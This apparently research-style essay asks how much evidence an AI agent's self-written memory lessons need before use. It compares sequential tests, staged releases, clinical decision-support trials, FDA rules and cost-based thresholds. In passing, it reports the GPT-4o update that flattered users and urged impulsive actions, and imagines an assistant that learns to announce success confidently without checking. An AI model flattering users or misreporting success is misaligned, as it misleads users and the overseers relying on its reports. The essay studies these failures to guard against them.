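A weaker lesson can still pass if it happens to win many of its early pairs. A lesson that wins 60% of untied pairs has about a 23% chance of reaching the threshold of 20 within 40 untied pairs, and less than a 50% chance even with unlimited pairs. At IBM's level of noise, it would take about 210 tasks to produce 40 untied pairs. A set of 40 tasks like ZayxShawn's would produce only about eight, and a lesson would have to win all of them to pass. Even a lesson that wins 70% of untied pairs would do so only 6% of the time.

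PACE has less statistical power than a fixed test run once at the end, partly because it can stop at any moment. With 40 untied pairs, it accepts a lesson with a 70% win rate about 68% of the time, compared with 81% for the fixed test, although PACE often finishes sooner.

ZayxShawn acknowledges the problem and considers PACE the wrong tool where real gains are tiny and missing one does more harm than a wrong acceptance. ZayxShawn proposes raising alpha or adding test tasks, and argues more broadly that false acceptances are usually the bigger danger. Adding tasks helps a lesson that wins more than 63% of its untied pairs, but it helps very little below that rate, because the lesson's total keeps shrinking as the test goes on.

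A smaller stake is a better remedy. The guarantee against false acceptance holds for any stake fixed in advance, because every such bet on a fair coin is fair. The figures below use the same arithmetic, with the acceptance threshold still at 20.

| Share of the total staked on each pair | Straight wins needed | Win rate above which the total grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 | 52.5% |
| 0.25 | 14 | 56.3% |
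| 0.50 | 8 | 63.1% |
| 0.75 | 6 | 71.2% |

A cautious gambler can profit from a small advantage but takes much longer to show a large one. The right stake therefore depends on how good the lesson is, which the test is meant to measure. Wu and colleagues avoid having to choose by dividing the starting total equally among the four stakes in the table and adding up the results. A sum of fair bets is still fair, so the guarantee still holds. A tester may not run all four separately and report only the best result.

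With the mixture, a lesson still passes the test after eight straight wins, or after ten wins with one loss, exactly as in PACE. But the mixed total eventually grows for any lesson that wins more than 52.5% of untied pairs, so PACE's single stake of one half seems hard to justify.

Even with mixed stakes, small gains take many tasks to detect. A lesson that wins 60% of untied pairs would need roughly 200 such pairs on average, which means over 1,000 tasks at IBM's level of noise, each attempted by both agents. A fixed test would need about 470 tasks to have an 80% chance of accepting a five-point improvement at an alpha of 5%. For a one-point improvement it would need nearly 12,000, because the number of tasks rises with the square of the precision required. Wu and colleagues also give a more cautious formula that requires no assumption about how often the two agents tie, and it gives about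 7,200 tasks for the five-point improvement. For comparison, IBM's two AppWorld test sets contain 585 tasks in total.

In industry, too, ordinary sampling plans can require prohibitively large samples when products are of very high quality, according to ISO's standard on sequential sampling (ISO, 2006). Users then tolerate more wrong decisions or, in extreme cases, stop sampling altogether.

One way to reduce the number of tasks needed is to test a lesson only on tasks where it applies. If the pagination rule matters in one task out of ten, its effect on those tasks is ten times its average effect across all tasks, so the test needs far fewer of them. But such a test cannot detect harm to other tasks.

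A test can also cover many lessons at once. If 19% of pairs were untied, DeepSeek's gain of 9.5 points from IBM's full set corresponds to winning about 75% of the untied pairs, the win rate that best suits PACE's stake. IBM's 168 tasks would then probably have been enough to accept the whole set. Divided equally, the gain is a twentieth of a point per lesson, far too small for any practical test to detect. But accepting the whole set would provide little evidence about whether any particular lesson helps.

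## The case for gradual release with quick withdrawal

Thousands of test tasks are hard to assemble in a laboratory, but a busy online service handles that many in a day. Release engineers, who bring new versions of software to users, gather much of their evidence from such services. They run modest checks on a change, then give it to a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old version. Monitoring software compares the two groups and withdraws the change if the users who received it fare worse. Engineers call this a staged release, or canarying, after the canaries that miners carried because bad air affected the birds first.

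The main argument for gradual release is that no test before release can fully reproduce real use. Hilton explained in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017) that Google's engineers have seen so many outages start with a release that they now assume any new version may contain bugs. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company introduces changes, explains that test environments differ from the real service and that tests cover only some of the situations that arise there. For example, IBM's pagination lesson would pass every test on accounts with five or fewer playlists but fail for a real user with six.

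Staged release also reverses the burden of proof. A release monitor keeps a lesson unless the results show that it does harm, whereas PACE discards a lesson unless the results show that it helps. The monitor will therefore usually keep a useless but harmless lesson. That is acceptable for most software changes, because somebody already wanted the new feature or repair, but a lesson written by a model has no such outside justification. An operator could require evidence of improvement during the release, but would then need about as many cases as a test before storage.

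### From first checks to full use

An operator begins with regression tests, which run the agent with the new lesson on tasks it already handles correctly. For the pagination lesson, these should include accounts with long lists. The tests only have to give reasonable confidence that the lesson is safe, so they can be far smaller than those PACE would need.

The operator also needs a way to turn off the lesson without affecting anything else. In an agent's memory, this can be a label that makes the retrieval software skip the entry. If a model has merged the new lesson with older ones, turning off the merged entry also removes the older advice, so the software has to keep the earlier versions.

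The lesson then goes to a small group chosen at random, and it is better to choose users than single tasks. Google warns that two requests from one client may reach different versions, and the new version's answer to the first request can then affect the second. The problem is worse for agents that share a memory, because a run that followed a bad lesson may write more bad lessons, which agents in the other group then read. Both groups would get worse together, and the comparison would show little difference. Google therefore recommends also checking absolute targets, such as a maximum failure rate.

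How long to monitor a release depends on how quickly cases arrive and how varied they are. Google advises choosing at most a dozen measurements, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Limits that are too strict cause false alarms, which may lead operators to ignore the monitor or turn it off. Both versions should run at the same time because use changes from day to day. For example, employees may file more expense claims at the end of the month, so comparing this week with last week could make a harmless lesson look bad. Like ACE's counters, the monitor cannot count failures that leave no trace.

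If the results are acceptable, the operator widens the release. A small first group is enough to reveal crashes and outright failures, while a larger second group can reveal subtler changes, such as a slight slowdown. If the results are bad at any stage, the switch turns the lesson off for everybody. Google has automated much of this work. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that analyses the key measurements during a change, so that the release process can then continue, roll back or alert a person.

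Continuous monitoring creates the same problem of repeated checks that PACE's betting rule solves, except that here the mistake would be withdrawing a harmless lesson. Netflix has tried sequential tests on its own deployments that limit the probability of such a false alarm, however many checks are run. The tests can compare the whole distribution of a measurement as well as its average, so they can detect a change that makes the slowest responses much slower without affecting the typical response.

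### How many failures a trial costs

Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks, and a new lesson raises this to 2%. The operator accepts a 5% risk of withdrawing a harmless lesson and wants an 80% chance of catching this one. The number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

The first bracket contains the normal-curve values for the two chosen risks. The second measures the chance variation in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the difference to detect.

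If the service handles 10,000 tasks a day and 1% of them use the lesson, collecting 1,825 cases takes 18 days. During that time the lesson causes about 18 extra failures. If all 182,500 tasks in that period had used the lesson, it would have caused about 1,825. The same formula gives very different results for other failure rates.

| Change in failure rate | Cases needed per group | Extra failures in the trial group | Days at 100 cases a day |
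|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,825 | 18 | 18 |
| 1% to 5% | 220 | 9 | 2 |
| 10% to 11% | 11,600 | 116 | 116 |
| 10% to 15% | 540 | 27 | 5 |

A one-point rise in the failure rate is much harder to detect in an agent that already fails often. The lower two rows are probably closer to current agents on difficult work, since IBM's DeepSeek agent still failed on about 11% of its test tasks with all 191 lessons. The table is slightly pessimistic because it assumes groups of equal size. In a 1% release, the other 99% of tasks provide a much more precise baseline, so about 900 cases with the lesson would be enough for the first row.

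The contrast between 18 failures and 1,825 overstates the benefit of a small release. If half of all tasks used the lesson, the service would collect 1,825 cases in under nine hours, still with only about 18 extra failures. A small share helps by limiting the damage while people work out that something is wrong. In Google's example, a version that fails on 20% of requests goes to 5% of the traffic, which adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate. The example assumes that engineers take equally long to notice and undo the problem whether the release is large or small. In the earlier example of the lesson, each day of delay would allow 100 extra failures after a full release and one after a 1% release.

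With an 80% chance of detection, one in five such lessons goes undetected in the first stage. The later stages, with more cases each day, provide further chances to catch these lessons but also put more users at risk.

The number of lessons is a bigger difficulty. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping trials can contaminate each other's measurements and are hard to track. At 18 days each, IBM's 191 lessons would take more than nine years. A larger share would shorten the wait. The operator could also release lessons in batches, but then it wouldn't know which lesson in a bad batch did the damage. A third option is to switch each lesson on for a separately chosen random group of users, so that every task provides evidence about many lessons at once, though lessons that affect one another would complicate the results.

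### Two outages that began with a data file

A staged release can be worthwhile for a lesson, even though a lesson is text rather than program code. Two companies released their programs in stages but sent out certain data files all at once, and both had large outages as a result.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not use these stages for the small files that describe the suspicious behaviour the program looks for. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it released one of these files, which crashed Windows on the machines that loaded it. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, according to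 TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the update had sent more than 8 million machines into a cycle of restarts.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new file that required the program to check a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20. The attempt to read the missing one brought down the system. An automatic validator had approved the file because it was also designed to expect 21. Earlier tests had used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the program had never needed to read it. The company trusted the new file partly because four earlier releases of the same type had gone well, but those had used the wildcard too, so their success was no evidence about the part that failed. A release to 1% of machines would have exposed the fault quickly, with perhaps 80,000 crashes.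 CrowdStrike has since introduced staged deployment for these files and observes the results of each stage before widening the release.

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites. One of its programs uses a list of about 60 traits to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. A database query produced a new list every five minutes, and the network sent it to every machine. On 18 November 2025, a change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The list grew past the program's limit of 200, so the program failed and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

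An automated test detected trouble three minutes after the first errors, but engineers took about two hours to identify the file they needed to restore. They had the old version back in place about three hours after the errors began. The delay was partly because the company was updating the database piece by piece. The query sometimes ran on an updated part and sometimes on an old one, so good and bad lists alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. The gradual change to the database made the diagnosis harder because the file that depended on it went everywhere at once.

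To withdraw a lesson quickly, an agent's operator would need a log of which lessons the agent read in each run and of any changes to the model and its tools. Otherwise the operator may see from the monitor that failures have doubled but not know which lesson to switch off.

In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare describes a new system that releases data files and settings gradually, monitors the network and reverses a bad change automatically. The company expects that the same faulty list would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. One of its services sent out more than 50 releases in a week, often with several under way at once, so Google's advice against overlapping trials evidently doesn't apply everywhere. That service releases changes to non-paying customers first. This limits the commercial damage, but the results apply to paying customers only to the extent that they use the service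 in similar ways.

Staging would probably have reduced both failures, so these outages are a poor guide to how often it works. Published figures on this are scarce. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that Waze, a navigation company that uses canary releases, estimates they can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Even if that is right, three quarters would still happen. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, recommends canaries as a safeguard while AI writes more of the world's software, and says that their company, CloudKitchens, uses them for over 80% of its service releases. The method is therefore practical on a large scale, but this doesn't show how much harm it prevents.

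### When the measurements look good

On 25 April 2025, after favourable tests, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had a problem that was harder to recognize than a crash. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that by 29 April free users had the earlier version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

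A small first release probably would not have prevented this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. If it had judged a trial by the same ratings, the flattering version might well have scored higher than the old one, and a wider trial would only have made it look more successful. Even a small trial would also have involved many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, and 1% of that is five million.

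Lessons can go wrong in the same way. An assistant that learns to announce success confidently may get better ratings from employees who don't check whether their expense claims went through. The monitor should therefore include a measure that the lesson was not written to improve, such as the number of claims the finance department later sends back. Such data takes longer to collect, which is a reason to extend the observation period even after there are enough cases.

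### What a rollback leaves behind

Withdrawing a change restores the software but does not reverse what the software has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but that did not by itself fix the machines that had crashed. On 29 July, ten days later, the company reported that the number of Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. Similarly, turning off a lesson does not cancel the duplicate expense claims that an agent submitted because of it, and OpenAI could not undo an impulsive decision that someone had made with its model's encouragement.

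The agent's own memory may need repair as well. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that undoing a change to a persistent memory may require restoring a saved copy. If runs that followed the bad lesson have since produced new lessons, switching off the original leaves those later lessons in place. Restoring the copy removes them, along with any good lessons from the same period. The log of which lessons each run had read would help here too, because the operator could use it to find and remove only the lessons that came from the bad one.

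Lonkar addresses the problem of irreversible effects by restricting what the agent may do during the trial. The operator can limit which users it serves, which tools and data it can reach, how many tool calls it makes, and its running time and budget. If an agent only reads and summarizes documents, limiting it to a small share of requests may be enough. For an agent that changes records, the operator may need to log proposed actions without carrying them out, or have a person approve them first. Lonkar adds that someone must have the authority to stop the trial, under conditions fixed in advance. The lesson must also stay unchanged throughout the trial, because a revised lesson is a new lesson that has not passed the earlier checks.

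Recording actions without carrying them out is a form of silent trial. Google describes a similar technique for ordinary software, in which the new version receives a copy of live requests and the system discards its responses. This works less well for an agent, which chooses each step based on the result of the last. If the system blocks the submission of an expense claim, the agent receives no genuine reply, and its later steps may be very different from those it would otherwise have taken. Human approval avoids this problem but takes someone's time. A person who sees a second request to submit the same claim can refuse it and learn something about the lesson before the company pays twice.

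Restrictions also limit what can be learned from the trial. If the agent may handle only small claims, the results are weak evidence about how it would handle large ones. Lifting a restriction should therefore begin a new period of observation.

Lonkar proposes a restricted trial only for candidates that have first passed a statistical test on fresh cases, a much higher bar than the release engineers' modest checks. In a simulation with 5,000 test cases per candidate and measurement, and another 5,000 to check the scoring, this test accepted no harmful candidates. But even when the scoring was unbiased, it accepted only 53% of the candidates that brought a large improvement. Lonkar had made the simulated scores extremely noisy, so in practice such a strict test may reject far fewer good candidates. The scheme has not been tested on a real agent.

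The modest checks seem sufficient for advice on fetching playlists, because a mistake that can be undone justifies a lower bar than one that can't. They are much harder to defend for advice on when to send a payment or delete a customer's records. The first failure in a live trial of such advice may be the loss the trial was supposed to prevent, so the evidence has to exist before the agent is allowed to act.

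## The case for evidence graded by risk, as in clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. Medicine often has to gather evidence before a mistake can hurt anyone, but how much proof this software needs depends on what wrong advice could do to the patient and on whether a clinician could recognize the mistake in time. A reminder to record a patient's weight can go into use after a quick check, whereas software that sets the dose of a dangerous drug has to go through trials first.

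The International Medical Device Regulators Forum sorts medical software into four risk categories, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences care. The categories range from software that only informs the treatment of a mild complaint, in the lowest, to software that diagnoses heart attacks, in the highest.

Agents' lessons differ in much the same way. If a person approves every expense claim, a bad lesson about receipts may waste a few minutes. If the agent submits claims by itself, the same lesson can lead to a duplicate payment. An operator who grades evidence by risk would therefore require much more of it in the second case.

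### What each stage of testing can show

Clinical software can go through four stages of testing, and Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has experience with something close to each. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes for errors during a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. Most users are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship.

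Developers usually start by running the software on past cases and comparing its advice with the known diagnosis or with experts' opinions. This puts no patient at risk, and they can repeat it after every change. But the records contain only the results of the treatment each patient received, so developers can't learn from them what would have happened if a clinician had followed different advice. Good results may also fail to carry over to other hospitals, as happened with a sepsis warning model from the software company Epic.

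In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that Penda's quality team reviewed the records of 100 randomly chosen cases from early use of the tool's first version. One record contained too little information to judge. The team rated 85 of the other 99 responses as good or outstanding, 14 as neutral and none as harmful, but finding no harmful responses among 99 is compatible with a harm rate of up to 3%. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that experts later examined 1,000 red alerts from the second version and judged 11 unsafe and another 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If 1.1% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 99 will contain no unsafe responses about a third of the time.

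In a silent trial, the software processes live cases and records its advice, but clinicians don't see it. This tests the software on current patients and on notes as clinicians write them. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who had no access to it, so Korom and colleagues could compare its alerts with physicians' ratings across all clinicians. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. For the choice of medical tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so those alerts didn't help identify which visits had a problem.

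A silent trial can't show whether clinicians will act on good advice, and it can prevent them from seeing a useful warning. One patient in the group whose clinicians had no access to the advice was a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat. The software produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them, and the patient died. Reviewers judged the death potentially preventable. Continuing a silent trial is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the advice would help.

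Using the software live on a small scale, under supervision, shows what people do with its advice. The 2022 DECIDE-AI guideline lists what a report on this stage should cover, including how the software fits into clinicians' work, whether they follow its advice, and what errors and harms occur. It is a reporting guideline, so it doesn't set a minimum standard for the results.

At Penda, the first month of live use exposed two problems that earlier tests had missed. Testing only the model's advice would have given no reason to expect either. With many clinicians using the tool at once, its responses often arrived too late to be useful, and Penda had to re-engineer the code. Clinicians who could see the alerts also left almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert as those who couldn't. Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits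 with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

A small live trial can't measure a modest benefit or rule out a rare harm. A randomized trial is better suited to measuring benefit because chance determines which clinicians or patients get the advice, so any other differences between the groups should be due to luck. But it takes longer, and it can only measure outcomes that occur often enough during the trial.

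### Fewer errors, but no clear effect on patients

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits in this period, although their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

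In the main period, after the first month, treatment errors were 13% less common and diagnostic errors 16% less common among clinicians with the tool. That is one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits and one fewer diagnostic error in every 18. These treatment figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, so their standard was evidently strict.

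The size of the improvement is uncertain. When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters judged written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

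Patients' own reports did not differ significantly between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Such reports can also be a poor measure of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

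The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested more directly whether patients benefited. It ran from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool, but the patients in the two groups came from very different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). That interval corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could not distinguish a small benefit from none. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 8,500 patients per group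 by the formula for comparing two groups in a staged release, nearly twice as many as the trial had. The real requirement would be higher, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

The trial did find that experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

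A rare but important success or harm makes almost no difference to an average over thousands of patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would have missed it on any other day. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

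Panels that write medical guidelines often use a method called GRADE to rate the certainty of such evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have serious flaws, disagree with each other, concern patients or outcomes other than those the guideline covers, or leave a wide margin of error, or if unfavourable results seem to be missing. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large. A panel would probably lower the rating of the Kenyan trial's result on treatment failure by at least one level for its margin of error. It might lower it by another if the guideline were for rural public hospitals, because all the trial's clinics belonged to one private urban network.

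GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the decision to recommend a measure, which also depends on the benefits, harms and costs. A panel can recommend a cheap and safe measure on weak evidence and reject a dangerous one supported by much stronger evidence. Similarly, a support count is very weak evidence that a lesson works, but it may be enough for a lesson about how to format a list.

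### When someone can check the advice

US law gives great weight to whether a clinician can check the advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out in full. In plain terms, the software must:

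1. not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. enable the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

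FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued the document on 29 January. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* what independent review requires. The software or its labelling should identify the intended user and the information the program needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated it. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and identify what is unknown.

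The clinician also needs time to use this information. FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because people can rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially under pressure. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that FDA cites only one journal article, from 2004, to support this concern.

The main change in January concerned software that gives a single recommendation. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, such software failed the third criterion because FDA required a list of options. According to the law firm Covington, this requirement was hard to apply when only one option made medical sense. The software still fails the criterion, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026),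 in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA can later withdraw this policy, known as enforcement discretion. Covington adds that FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate."

Faruq and Deoras gave pairs of examples that show how a small difference can bring software back under regulation.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA would regulate | Reason for the difference |
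|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours | Too urgent for independent review |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Analyses a signal |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | May need immediate treatment |

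These criteria determine whether FDA oversees the software, not how much evidence it needs. They also depend more on whether someone can check the advice than on how much harm it could do. The wrong antibiotic can kill a patient, yet software that recommends one may avoid FDA review because a clinician is supposed to catch the mistake. Severity matters mainly through exceptions. The exclusion does not cover software in the highest-risk class of devices, and the government can bring other software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that software giving risk scores or likely diagnoses may now reach clinicians without proper validation.

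The Kenyan trial casts some doubt on the assumption that clinicians check advice well. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, their checks seem to have been much less reliable than the advice. Experts considered 918 of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the alert unjustified in 716 cases.

On 7 January, the day after it revised this guidance, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The withdrawn document was FDA's version of the international forum's advice on matching evidence to risk. Developers had to show that the software's output had an accepted connection to the patient's condition, was calculated correctly, and was clinically meaningful for the intended patients. Sheppard Mullin sees the January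 changes as a significant shift, while Covington sees no fundamental deregulation in the revised decision-support guidance. In the 29 January version of that guidance, FDA still lists the forum's own copy of the withdrawn document among the policies it intends to be consistent with, so it has evidently not abandoned the approach altogether.

One easy safeguard for agents' lessons, suggested by the fourth criterion, is to store the basis for each lesson next to its text. If IBM's pagination rule had come with the page limit it relied on and a link to the service's documentation, a reviewer could probably have found the mistake within minutes. This only works if someone reviews the lesson before the agent uses it. When an agent acts on a lesson seconds after reading it, nobody checks the basis as a clinician would, so the protection has to come from earlier testing.

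### Approving changes in advance

One objection to the medical approach is that it would be too slow for thousands of small lessons. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for 86 days, and the journal accepted the report almost 11 months after enrolment ended. Agweyu and colleagues warn that newer models are likely to perform better than the one they tested. A lesson about a website could easily be out of date before a similar trial finished.

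Supporters can reply that medicine doesn't test every piece of advice separately. In the 2025 study, researchers evaluated AI Consult as a tool rather than running a trial of each of the 155,450 responses it gave clinicians. An operator could likewise approve a class of lessons and a procedure for testing them, then accept each lesson that passes.

FDA formally applies this idea to medical devices that change after approval. In 2022, Congress authorized the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes each planned update, the test it must pass, and its likely benefits and risks. If an update fits the description and passes the test, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. For example, a plan for software that detects fractures might allow retraining on images from new X-ray machines, provided the software still finds a stated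 share of fractures in a fixed set of test images. Extending the software from adults to children would require a separate application if the plan did not cover that change.

A plan for an agent's memory might allow new lessons about reading and sorting data after a short regression test. Lessons that affect payments might need a paired comparison on fresh cases, a silent trial, and human approval of the first few payments. The plan could exclude lessons about deleting records, so a person would have to examine each one. Most lessons would then need only a quick automatic check, leaving people time to examine the few that could do serious damage.

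The operator would still need evidence that the quick check works. By the zero-failure formula, experts would have to test a random sample of 299 lessons that passed the check and find none harmful to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such lessons are harmful. This is a lot of work, but the resulting evidence supports every later lesson in the class.

That confidence extends to later lessons only if they resemble the ones in the sample. Switching the model that writes the lessons, or giving the agent new tools, could make the audit irrelevant, just as CrowdStrike's earlier trouble-free releases were no guide to the faulty one. A series of updates can also add up to a gradual decline, even if each one passes its test.

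The operator also has to put each lesson in the right class, which can be difficult from the text alone. IBM's original pagination rule looks like advice about reading data, and it is mostly harmless when the data is a list of playlists. But if an agent had to list the accounts still in use and delete all the others, following the rule and stopping after the first page would make it delete accounts that people need. The required evidence therefore has to depend on what the agent can do after reading the lesson, and the retrieval software should keep a lesson tested only on playlists out of tasks that delete records.

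## The case for setting the threshold from the costs of error

An operator who sorts lessons by risk knows that advice about payments needs more evidence than advice about playlists, but not how much more. The operator can use decision theory to calculate this from the harm that each kind of mistake would do. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the underlying argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner argued that people should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

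### From the cost of a mistake to a threshold

Suppose a lesson about expense claims will save a company B hours of staff time if it helps and waste H hours if it harms. If the chance that it helps is p, storing it gains pB hours on average and loses (1 − p)H. Storing it is better than discarding it when the gain is larger, which means when

p > H / (B + H).

If B and H are both 5 hours, the threshold is 50%. If the lesson affects payments and a mistake would take 95 hours to fix, the threshold is 95%.

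A reversible trial lowers H because the operator can end the loss by withdrawing a harmful lesson, while a good lesson continues to save time. If the trial always stopped a harmful lesson after a twentieth of the damage, H would fall from 95 hours to 4.75 and the threshold from 95% to 49%. If the trial missed the harm one time in five, the average loss would be 22.8 hours and the threshold 82%. The value of a trial therefore depends heavily on how reliably it detects harm, and a trial does not lower H at all when the first failure causes the whole loss.

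Physicians have the same problem when deciding whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a threshold for this decision. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H) in *The threshold model revisited*, which is another form of the formula above. B is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and H is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't.

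Few physicians use the formula. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones physicians follow. This may be because people don't weigh benefits and harms equally. If a company minds an hour lost through an agent's mistake twice as much as an hour of ordinary work, H doubles and the threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

### What a passed test means

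To use the rule, an operator needs the probability that a lesson helps. As with Bell's shipments, a significance level alone isn't enough to calculate that probability, because it also depends on what share of all the proposed lessons are useful.

If 20 of 100 proposed lessons help, a test with an alpha of 5% and a power of 80% will on average pass 16 of them, along with four of the 80 useless ones. A lesson that passes therefore has an 80% chance of being a real improvement. If only ten of the 100 help, the test will on average pass eight of them and 4.5 useless ones, and the chance falls to 64%.

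The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after passing = odds before × power / alpha.

Passing this test multiplies the odds that a lesson helps by 16. If one lesson in five helps, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 4 to 1 after a pass. That is enough for the lesson with a 50% threshold but not for the payment lesson, whose 95% threshold requires odds of 19 to 1. For one pass to be enough for the payment lesson, the operator would have to believe beforehand that at least 54% of such lessons help.

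These figures are averages over all the lessons that pass, and a lesson that barely passes deserves less confidence. Under the usual normal approximation, a result at the cutoff is about 2.7 times as likely to come from a lesson with the stated improvement as from a useless one. If one lesson in five helps, a lesson with that result has about a 40% chance of being useful, so storing it would be a mistake even when B and H are equal. With the same number of test tasks, the best alpha would be about 3.6% for equal costs and 0.14% for the payment lesson. At 0.14%, the test would also reject about 69% of the payment lessons that help.

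This calculation overstates the expected harm from accepting lessons. It assumes that every lesson that doesn't help does the full harm H, but many only take up space in the prompt, and harmful lessons pass less than 5% of the time. An operator with enough data could estimate the probability and harm separately for useless and harmful lessons.

### When another test is worth running

A test has value only if its result could change the decision. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer used this idea to derive two limits on the probability of disease. The physician should test only when the probability falls between them, treat without testing when it is higher, and withhold treatment without testing when it is lower, because even a positive result would not then make treatment worthwhile.

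The table gives the same limits for a lesson, as the range of prior chances for which the test is worth running. It assumes that B is 5 hours and that the test has an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%.

| Cost of the test | Range if H is 5 hours | Range if H is 95 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% to 83% | 54% to 99% |
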